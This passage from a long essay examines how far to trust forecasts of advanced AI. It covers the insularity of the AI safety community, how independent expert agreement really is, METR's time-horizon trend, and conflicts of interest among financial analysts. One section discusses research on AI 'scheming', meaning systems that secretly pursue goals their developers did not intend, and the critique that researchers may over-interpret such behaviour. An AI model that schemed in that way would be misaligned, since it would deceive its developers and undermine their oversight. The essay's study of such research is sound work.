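Roytburg and Miller also claim that the connection between the camps depends on a small elite. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were random. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people co-writing with many others, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

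Co-authorship is also a poor guide to who reads whom, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, and a sample of conference papers leaves out most of the forecasting debate.

### A separate publishing system

Safety researchers publish much of their work through channels they built themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a system in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the community. Many papers go straight to a preprint server, as they do elsewhere in machine learning. Others first appear on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in rationality, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and its moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

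The main advantage of the forums is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". The forums also offer detailed, good-faith discussion that traditional journals seldom provide. Personal contacts save time in hiring too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been hiring, said that friends of the community don't need the vetting that a stranger does.

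The community loses criticism from people who don't share its assumptions. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep rediscovering methods the field already had. Someone eventually notices that kind of mistake, but a shared mistake about how fast AI will improve could last much longer.

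Academic review isn't a very high standard. Overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT, and one of the biggest conferences has had to condemn the practice. Reviewers also couldn't check a forecast for 2035. Forecasters need readers who have different assumptions and some reason to look for errors, and LessWrong has fewer of them than you might expect from its volume of comments.

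The demand for speed also affects which forecasts get outside criticism. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described how someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. People with the shortest timelines therefore have the strongest reason to skip slow review. They may be right to skip it if their timelines are correct, but outsiders then have less evidence for judging the most dramatic claims.

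Companies filter what their researchers publish in a different way. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. If these accounts are typical, the public record of company research is too optimistic even when every paper is honest. Transformer has the same main funder as many safety organisations, so the article comes from inside the network it criticises. This gives its criticism somewhat more weight than it would have from an opponent.

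### Who is most certain

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that people at a middle distance from a technology trust it most. In MacKenzie's account, the people who produce technical knowledge have a fair amount of doubt about it, because they remember the awkward test results and the assumptions behind the calculations. People who are committed to the technology but only use the knowledge have the least doubt, since they see only a tidy result. Outsiders who distrust the institution, or who favour a rival technology, have the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the line starts fairly high, dips in the middle to form the "certainty trough", and then climbs.

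If this holds for AI forecasts, people further from a forecast's source would be more confident in it. The person who built a model of AI progress knows which parameters were guesses, while an investor or official who likes the conclusion may remember only the year. Todd describes confusion over AI 2027 between the most likely course of events and the median, and that distinction is the sort of detail that gets lost when a forecast is repeated. An outsider who hears a confident forecast secondhand should check the original, where the forecaster often says much more about the uncertainty.

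Myanna Lahsen tested the idea on climate modellers by interviewing them and the atmospheric scientists around them, and by spending time with them at work. Their models simulate the whole atmosphere, and people at several sites build different parts, so a scientist can be an expert on one component and take the rest on trust. This made it difficult for her to tell producers from users. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify a model's shortcomings. Someone who has worked on a simulation for years has reasons to believe in it, and may spend little time looking at real clouds.

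AI forecasting has the same difficulty. An engineer who trains large models is close to the technology, but may have got her views about 2035 second-hand. A forecasting group produces the forecast, but often has to rely on the companies' own accounts of what their newest systems can do. Both sides of the debate still appeal to closeness. Believers in fast progress say that people inside the labs can see what is coming, while sceptics say that ordinary AI researchers are far less excited than a few famous people.

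Recent survey evidence supports the sceptics' version. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to surveys that treat AI researchers as having special insight into the future. They mainly criticise a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. They argue that such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

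In June and July 2024, researchers invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, ahead of misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk made up 3.4% of answers.

Their objection to the older survey is partly right, since many AI researchers may never have practised forecasting. But their own result doesn't conflict with the older one. A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still worry more about the fraud and propaganda she sees every week.

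The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put "alignment and control", "advanced AI", unspecified "safety" and "disempowerment" in separate categories, and adding all of these brings the total to at most 12%, which is still a minority. Researchers may well have changed their minds since 2024.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, with more uncertainty among those closest to the technology. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they report no measure of how certainty changes with distance. They found that researchers have many different worries, which is not the same as being uncertain. When they asked researchers whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed, so three quarters took a side.

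Answering that question requires a prediction. So does answering one in a smaller survey that they cite more favourably, in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If researchers have no special insight into the future, this applies to their doubts about AGI as much as to their fears of extinction.

Researchers in companies were more likely than others to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), perhaps because insiders see how far the product falls short of the advertising. They were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as one would expect from people whose employers sell it.

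### What commitment did for the moon scientists

The best-known sociological study of committed scientists is Ian Mitroff's *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, which reports on more than 40 scientists who worked on the Apollo missions. Mitroff interviewed each scientist four times over three years, between landings, as new data arrived. He wanted to know whether some would hold on to their favourite theories about the Moon whatever the data showed.

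When asked which colleagues were most committed to their pet hypotheses and least likely to change their minds, the scientists kept naming the same three. The whole group then rated these three, two other colleagues and themselves on scales such as biased to impartial and brilliant to dull. They rated the three as biased, aggressive and rigid, but also as the most creative people in the programme. Over the three years, the scientists saw virtually no change in these three colleagues' positions.

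Mitroff concludes that commitment can serve science. Several of his interviewees said that nobody would put up with the difficulty of lunar research without an emotional stake in the answer. One argued that someone has to present each side of the evidence, and that unbiased scientists would not make some of the arguments. On this view, no individual has to be impartial, because scientists test each other's theories by trying to refute them.

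*Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff's journal article on the project, claims more generally that scientists follow both the official norms of science, such as judging a claim without regard to who makes it, and their opposites. Mitroff did not think either set could work alone. Phil Davis, in a mailing-list post, quotes the warning that "if any were unrestrained, science would probably collapse".

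The link between stubbornness and creativity may come from selection. These scientists were among the most prestigious to study the lunar rocks, and a stubborn person without good ideas would probably not have obtained any samples. The two traits could therefore go together in this group even if they are unrelated among scientists in general. The ratings also measured reputation, so a scientist known for never changing his mind may get little credit when he does.

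Mitroff admits that the paper does not show in detail how objectivity emerges from this partisanship. In the lunar case, much of it must have come from the rocks that missions brought back every few months, since none of the camps controlled that evidence. Even so, an outsider who trusted the most impressive advocate in 1969 would probably have been wrong about the Moon's origin, because the explanation that most planetary scientists later adopted, a giant collision with the young Earth, was not a leading theory at the time.

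AI forecasters also get new data, since they can compare each new model with the progress they expected. But their largest disagreements are about what happens after AI surpasses people, and they have no such data to settle those. Partisanship is also less useful when one side has far more advocates than the other, as Sempere thinks happened with AI risk.

In an interview, one scientist told Mitroff that "the statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in," because nobody listens to neutral statements. Another said that to be heard you have to be just outrageous enough. AI forecasters compete for attention at least as hard. If they exaggerate in the same way, their private estimates are probably closer together than the public debate suggests, and anonymous surveys and bets may be better guides to what they believe than essays and interviews.

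### When committed researchers interpret ambiguous behaviour

Commitment does more damage when the evidence is open to interpretation and the people interpreting it all want to know the same thing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, makes this argument about research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, when researchers who badly wanted to talk to apes interpreted what may have been imitation and begging as sentences.

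In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues accept that most safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI. They think this worry is part of the problem, because worried people may be "naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". They add that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community wrote most of the papers that claim to find scheming. Mitroff's defence of commitment relies on rivals testing each other's claims, and a community like this may not contain enough rivals.

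Defenders of scheming research can reply that a motive to over-interpret doesn't show which results are wrong. Sceptics, in turn, are tempted to dismiss every worrying result as role-play or a badly designed test. Both responses are reasonable, and they suggest checking whether the researchers counted how often the behaviour occurred or picked out a striking transcript, and whether it also occurred when nothing in the instructions encouraged it. The journalist Sigal Samuel, whom Transformer also quotes, reads Summerfield and colleagues as asking for more rigour because they take the danger seriously.

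The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in the hope of showing that an ape could form sentences. When he later studied the videotapes, he saw that Nim's teachers had prompted many of the signs, and he published the opposite conclusion. He had been as committed as anyone in ape research, but he had kept recordings that could prove him wrong. An outsider can look for a similar record from a forecaster, such as a written prediction with a date and a clear test.

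### Forecasts that recruit money and people

Technology forecasts can change the technology they predict, and researchers in the "sociology of expectations" study how. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many ventures in science and technology depend on promises to keep their momentum, especially when they still need investors' money but no one has shown that the product is useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, introduced a journal issue on how such expectations attract investment and guide research.

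Harro van Lente, who co-wrote that introduction, described how a promise can turn into an obligation. Researchers say something will be possible in ten years. Funders who believe them set up a programme, students train for it, and competitors join for fear of missing out. By then the researchers have to deliver, and so does everyone who followed them. The usual example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chip makers later planned their investments around that pace, partly because each assumed its rivals would keep to it.

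Forecasts of powerful AI draw people into the field in the same way, and so do warnings about it. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. In the early 2010s, some of the people who took the prospect of very capable AI most seriously, and wanted it to go well for humanity, joined companies that were trying to build it, such as DeepMind, because they had more resources there than at a university.

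This makes it harder to judge whether a forecast was any good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening by 2035 if nobody expects it, and that belief in it brings in money and talent:

chance of the breakthrough = 10% + half of the probability that people believe

If an executive convinces everyone that the breakthrough has a 60% chance, the actual chance rises to 40%. The forecast has made the breakthrough much more likely, but it is still too high. Only a forecast of 20% would be accurate once everyone believed it. A success in 2035 would therefore not show that the executive had understood the technology better than a doubter who had said 10%.

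Warnings work in the other direction, because people who give them usually hope to be wrong. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if nobody worries, and that for every ten percentage points of risk people believe in, they take precautions that lower the chance by two points. A forecaster who persuades everyone that the risk is 80% reduces it to 14%. The disaster probably doesn't happen, and the forecaster looks like an alarmist despite having cut the risk by more than half. A forecaster who said 80% when the true risk was negligible would look the same.

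Expectations also feed back into forecasts. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, a review by van Lente, starts from the observation that informal expectations pervade technological development, so they always influence the material that formal forecasters work with. An AI forecaster who extrapolates spending on data centres is partly extrapolating what investors believe, and some of those investors have read AI forecasts. When the spending rises, the forecaster may take it as independent confirmation, even though some of it reflects the forecaster's own opinion or a friend's.

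## How much agreement between forecasters adds

Outsiders usually trust a forecast more when several well-informed people make it. How much more they should trust it depends on how each person reached it. Ten people who worked it out separately are much better evidence than one who worked it out and nine who believed the first, but an outsider who only counts names can't tell the two cases apart.

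### Goldman's proof

Goldman asks what an outsider should conclude when two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio of their joint opinion splits into two parts:

ratio for X and Y together = [P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not-H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, and not-H)]

The left-hand bracket is the evidence from X alone, and the right-hand bracket is what Y adds to it.

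Suppose X is a guru and Y is a follower who believes whatever X believes. Once X believes H, Y is certain to believe it too, whether H is true or false. The right-hand bracket is then 1 divided by 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing, and neither does the agreement of any further followers. This is so even though the followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs.

The bracket is still 1 if Y accepts only 40% of X's opinions, as long as Y accepts the false ones as often as the true ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y may seem independent-minded and often disagree with X without giving the outsider any new evidence.

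Forecaster Y's agreement with forecaster X is useful only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Ideally the two are conditionally independent, which means that only the truth links their opinions. Two good forecasters would still agree often, because both tend to be right, so frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that anyone copied.

The figures in this example are invented to show how large the differences are. An outsider starts with even odds on H, and X is four times as likely to believe H when H is true as when it is false.

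| What the outsider learns | Ratio that Y adds | Combined ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X believes H | none | 4 | 80% |
| An independent Y, as reliable as X, agrees | 4 | 16 | 94% |
| A pure follower agrees | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| A partial follower agrees | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 | 6 | 86% |
| A partial follower disagrees | 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 | 1 | 50% |

The partial follower agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong. The follower's agreement adds little, but disagreement cancels everything the outsider learned from X. People who usually side with a group are therefore most informative when they disagree with it.

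By the same arithmetic, a small group can outweigh a large one. Suppose three independent experts believe H, while a guru and 20 pure followers reject it, and each opinion would have a ratio of 4 on its own. The three experts together have a ratio of 64 in favor of H, and the other 21 people together have a ratio of 4 against it, so the outsider should end up 94% confident in H. Goldman's own example assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do, so creationists would not become more credible than the scientists just by outnumbering them.

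The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that outsiders could treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise, and so give weight to how many of them agree. Goldman disagreed because outsiders should expect that people in the same field have very often learned from the same person, even if they have never influenced each other.

### Two ways to make agreement useful

Goldman describes two ways Y can come to agree with X and still add evidence, because in each Y might have caught any mistake X made. Y can reach the belief by a separate path, like a second eyewitness or a laboratory that runs its own experiment. Y can also start from X's reasons and check them, by looking for objections that X never considered and finding that they fail.

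AI forecasters often start from the same evidence, so most of their agreement can't count as independent confirmation. The most important evidence they share is METR's measurements of AI models' "time horizon", the length of software task a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs for the task. For years the time horizon has doubled roughly every few months, and many forecasters extrapolate from that trend.

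Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. They define this as AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. All four reasons they list concern time horizons. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged the year's progress by the same measure. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, extended METR's trend to predict a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this prediction already looked too cautious by March.

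If several capable forecasters draw similar conclusions from METR's numbers, it is less likely that any of them misread the data, but their agreement does little to show that the data measure the right thing. However many forecasters rely on one source, their agreement can't be stronger evidence than the source unless they add information of their own.

When forecasters rely on the same source, a mistake in it affects all of them at once. METR (2026) corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates of recent AI models' time horizons by up to 20%. The effect on forecasts was small, because a time horizon that doubles every four months grows enough to offset a 20% reduction in about six weeks. But other errors could be larger. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released early in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from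 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because the model could already do most of the test.

Outsiders have checked METR's analysis, which is the critical kind of agreement that Goldman wants. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A given number of doublings therefore doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

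In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring because errors in the doubling time matter more for long forecasts. If models double their horizon every four months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon moves the date at which they reach a given horizon by only about five months. But ten more doublings take 40 months at that rate and 50 months if each takes five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, the doubling time might change as well.

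These checks reuse METR's tasks, so they can't show whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tried to find out by comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with separate data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

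Naam had already argued against an imminent intelligence explosion. The comparison also relies on METR horizons estimated from a general index of AI ability, and it includes little about Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. But the gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. METR's tests and the companies' data may both be right about different kinds of work, since tasks that a computer can grade are tidier than most of what researchers do. A match between the figures would have supported METR's trend much more than another forecast built on that trend.

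### One report and several forecasts

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters shifted their predictions towards earlier dates within a week. On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

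The next day, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 9 November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study had "updated many towards shorter timelines". A day later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They use this term for AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

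In August, three of the six had given median dates for the easier Automated Coder milestone that ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Their later agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they name METR's study as the single biggest source of the change. Cotra did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, and thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. An outsider who had already taken METR's estimate into account should hardly become more confident in it because these people accepted it.

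Lifland and colleagues did not simply follow METR, however. Their own model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance, so they had a reason to doubt METR's estimate and would probably have rejected it if it had seemed careless. But they could not check it closely, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

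METR's own agreement with Anthropic's forecast is stronger evidence. Anthropic had said that it might soon reach the threshold, and METR agreed after seeing internal evidence that could have led it to a much lower estimate. But Anthropic supplied that evidence, so METR's conclusion was only partly independent.

Forecasters can also overestimate how independent their own methods are. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predicted the arrival of the Automated Coder from time horizons, company revenue, and "coding uplift" (how many times faster AI makes software engineers). The three methods gave similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecasts were robust. The agreement is some evidence of this, because revenue and time horizons could easily have given dates in different decades. But the same people chose the assumptions for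 all three methods, and they knew what the earlier method had predicted.

One of those assumptions rested partly on deference to other forecasters. Kokotajlo thought that AI currently multiplied engineers' speed by 2 and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a multiplier, or uplift, of 20. In this model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so it has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would put the Automated Coder in late 2027. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, and got May 2028.

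Kokotajlo disclosed the deference, and it was probably sensible, since employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. It may well have made the forecast more accurate, but it also made Kokotajlo's agreement with Lifland less informative, because Kokotajlo's number already partly reflected Lifland's opinion.

### Surveys, platforms and sceptics

Collecting many opinions through surveys and forecasting platforms doesn't make those opinions independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as "independent" approaches. All three have moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues think this consistency strengthens the signal. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social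 networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

The warning seems to weaken the argument considerably. On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Its users can usually see the community's forecast and read one another's comments before forecasting. Survey respondents answer privately, but they follow the same news. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so thousands of people may have been reacting to one event. They could all be right to react to it, but a median counts each respondent equally, even if they all relied on the same evidence.

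Shared reviewers make the problem harder to see. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan for feedback on their review. Consulting people who disagree so strongly is good practice and probably removed some mistakes, but if the review agrees with any of the three, an outsider can't treat it as an entirely separate opinion. Language models from three companies wrote most of the review's text, under human direction. If many forecasters ask the same few models to summarise the debate, they will share another input, which few of them may think to disclose.

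People who expect slow change have shared inputs too. Several of them rely on the same historical research, which found that factories took decades to become more productive after they adopted electricity. Sceptics also had good reason to cite a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and METR thought this was an underestimate because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. A sceptical conclusion based only on the older experiment depends on a single source just as much as a forecast based only on time horizons does.

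Agreement between opponents is usually more informative, because they have shown that they don't simply follow each other. For example, the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration both expected very capable AI this century, although they disagreed about extinction. They had read much of the same material, so their opinions weren't fully independent, but social pressure probably doesn't explain their agreement.

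### Healthy and excessive dependence

The fact that a group's members rely on one another isn't enough reason to dismiss the group. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that all science works this way. Scientists often can't repeat their co-authors' work, and they ignore some lines of research because their colleagues have abandoned them. A biologist may rely on evolutionary theory without being an expert in it. People who deny climate change exploit this reliance by calling the scientific consensus "groupthink".

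Levy argues that outsiders can't tell healthy from excessive deference without detailed knowledge of the field, because the right amount differs even between neighbouring specialities. This is a serious problem for any outsider who wants to use Goldman's proof, because applying it requires knowing how often Y would agree with X when X is wrong.

AI forecasters often name their data, thank their reviewers and explain why they changed their minds, as Lifland and colleagues did. A layperson can use this information to avoid counting METR's study four times. It is harder to tell whether the forecasters trust METR too much. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. If they are right, a forecaster who ignored it would be more independent but less accurate. A shared source is therefore a reason to give less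 weight to the forecasters' agreement, but not to distrust each forecast.

### When a community can communicate too much

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer model in 2007 to study whether scientists learn better when they share less. The scientists choose repeatedly between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses whichever method currently looks better, sees their own results and those of certain colleagues, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. All of them are honest and want to find the better method.

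Communities in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours found the better method more often, but more slowly, than communities in which everyone heard from everyone. When everyone sees the same results, a run of unlucky ones can lead them all to abandon the new method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that the advantage of having fewer connections mostly disappears unless the problem is difficult, for example because the methods are almost equally good or the scientists have little data.

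The model only partly fits AI forecasting. METR will continue to test new AI systems whatever forecasters believe, so a shared mistake doesn't stop new evidence from arriving. But people choose what to measure, and if everyone is satisfied with time horizons, few will develop alternatives. The AI Futures Project began to use coding uplift and revenue because it saw large weaknesses in the older method. Alternatives are also becoming more valuable, since METR's own *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

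In 2010 Zollman modeled scientists who begin with extreme beliefs. Their stubbornness also stopped the community from abandoning a good method too early, so it could substitute for limited communication. But when the scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they stayed divided. Mitroff's moon scientists were stubborn, but they all had to explain the same rocks and answer each other's objections. AI forecasters who have taken strong public positions and mostly read their own side are closer to the stubborn, poorly connected scientists in Zollman's model.

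## How money and careers affect forecasts

The scientists in Zollman's models care only about finding the better method, but real forecasters also have salaries, grants and careers to think about. Nobody can yet measure how much these distort forecasts of AGI, because the right answer isn't known. In finance, thousands of people predict similar things and learn within a year or two who was right, so economists have been able to study how their predictions relate to who pays them.

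### Analysts whose banks had something to sell

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank known as the lead underwriter organises the sale. The bank usually also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. If an analyst criticises a client, the bank can lose its next deal. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack report that analysts who helped to win deals could get bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't.

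To test whether this affected the advice, they took 391 American companies that went public in 1990 or 1991 and collected the 214 "buy" recommendations analysts issued on them in their first year on the market. The underwriters' own analysts issued 112, and analysts at other firms issued 102. The returns below are relative to companies of similar size.

| | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
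|---|---|---|
| Average return in the 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Average return in the three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Average return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |
| Recommended shares that beat similar companies over that year | 41% | 51% |

The underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which suggests they were trying to prop up the price. Investors seem to have suspected this, since they reacted less to these recommendations, but they didn't discount them nearly enough. A lack of skill doesn't explain why these recommendations did worse, because at 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, analysts did better when recommending other banks' clients than their own.

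The bias is large on average, but it is little help in judging any single recommendation. Four in ten of the shares that underwriters recommended still did better than those of similar companies, so an investor who assumed these analysts were always wrong would also have made many mistakes.

Underwriters also know more about their clients than other banks do, because they inspect a company before selling its shares. Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, argues that biased research could therefore help investors. A bank's analysts could pass on good news that the company itself could not announce without too much risk under securities law. Michaely and Womack looked for such an advantage and found none. Shares that independent analysts recommended did well whether or not the underwriter also recommended them. Shares that only the underwriter recommended fell 18% behind similar companies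 over two years.

People inside AI companies have a similar advantage, since they see new models months before the public does. Their advantage may be more useful than an underwriter's, because a model's abilities are easier to test than a company's future profits. But the finance results are a reason not to assume that inside knowledge outweighs the bias that comes with it.

Michaely and Womack could not tell from share prices whether the analysts were dishonest. A bank may win a company's business because it honestly values the company more highly than its rivals do, and its analysts may simply keep that view. The researchers described their results to 26 finance professionals and asked which explanation was better. Twenty-three chose the deliberate conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The poll was small and was about other people's motives, though the bankers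 had no obvious reason to think badly of their own profession.

Bias in AI forecasts may come more from sincere belief than from financial interest. A company that is trying to build AGI attracts people who already think AGI is possible, and many of them would make the same forecasts if they owned no shares, so removing the financial incentive would not remove this bias.

### Careers and optimism

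Employers can also make forecasts more optimistic by choosing whom to promote. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on the analysts' pay, so they recorded moves between high-status houses such as Goldman Sachs and smaller, less prestigious ones.

Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were usually more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less for analysts covering companies that their own employer had underwritten, and during the stock-market boom of the late 1990s.

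Hong and Kubik mention Jonathan Cohen, a Merrill Lynch analyst who valued technology companies by traditional methods and refused to accept the figures that the companies' managers gave him. After he left, Merrill hired Henry Blodget, who was willing to accept them. When the internet shares that Blodget had promoted collapsed, the firm assigned him to cover Microsoft, a job that many analysts wanted.

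Promotions can skew the forecasts the public hears even when every forecaster is honest. If a firm promotes its honest optimists, its best-known analysts will be optimists after a few years. An AI company that gives its most confident researchers the largest teams and the most public roles would have the same effect.

Hong and Kubik can't show that optimism caused the promotions, because optimists may also be better at talking to clients. But the link between optimism and promotion was strongest where the employer had most to gain from optimism, which is hard to explain by skill with clients.

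### Standing out and fitting in

Some economists keep publishing forecasts far from the average of many forecasts, even though that average is public and nearly always more accurate than any one forecaster. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, explain this with a model in which employers pay for both accuracy and publicity. The publicity goes to whoever gets the number right, and if several forecasters do, they share it.

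Suppose 100 forecasters all agree that there is a 40% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of 5% growth, and that they care only about publicity, which is shared equally among those who turn out to be right. If everybody predicts 2%, each has a 40% chance of getting a hundredth of the attention. Someone who switches to 5% has a 10% chance of getting all of it. People keep switching until 40 of them predict 2% and ten predict 5%, with the rest spread over the other outcomes in the same way. The public then sees wide disagreement among forecasters who all hold the same opinion.

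Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms made between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts by industrial corporations, which mostly use them for their own planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Those by independent forecasters, who have to build a reputation, differed by 0.82 points. This fits the model, but the independents also had the largest errors, so some may simply have been worse at forecasting.

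Reputation can also pull forecasters towards the consensus. Suppose most people expect AGI in 2040, and a forecaster's own research points to 2030. If she trusts both equally, her honest forecast is 2035. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show why she may name a later year if she wants to look well informed:

1. Good researchers tend to find evidence that points close to the truth, and her best guess at the truth is 2035. She would therefore like people to think that her research pointed to 2035.
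2. An honest person with that evidence would forecast the midpoint between 2035 and 2040.
3. So she says 2037 or 2038.

Her audience will eventually work this out and stop taking the number at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasts then become vaguer, but not biased in either direction. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, she would instead move her forecast from 2035 towards 2030, because she would share the prize with fewer people if she were right. According to the research Ottaviani and Sørensen cite, economists' and analysts' errors fit the contest better.

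Public forecasting about AI resembles an economic forecasting contest. If AGI arrives in 2027, the people who predicted that year will be famous, and if it doesn't, most of them will be largely forgotten. A critic who predicts that the AI industry will collapse next year has much the same chance of fame. But while the winner of an economic forecasting contest has to wait for the figures, AI forecasters can also get attention before anyone checks their predictions. Someone who predicts AGI by 2040 can have a whole career before then.

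### What people learn at an AI company

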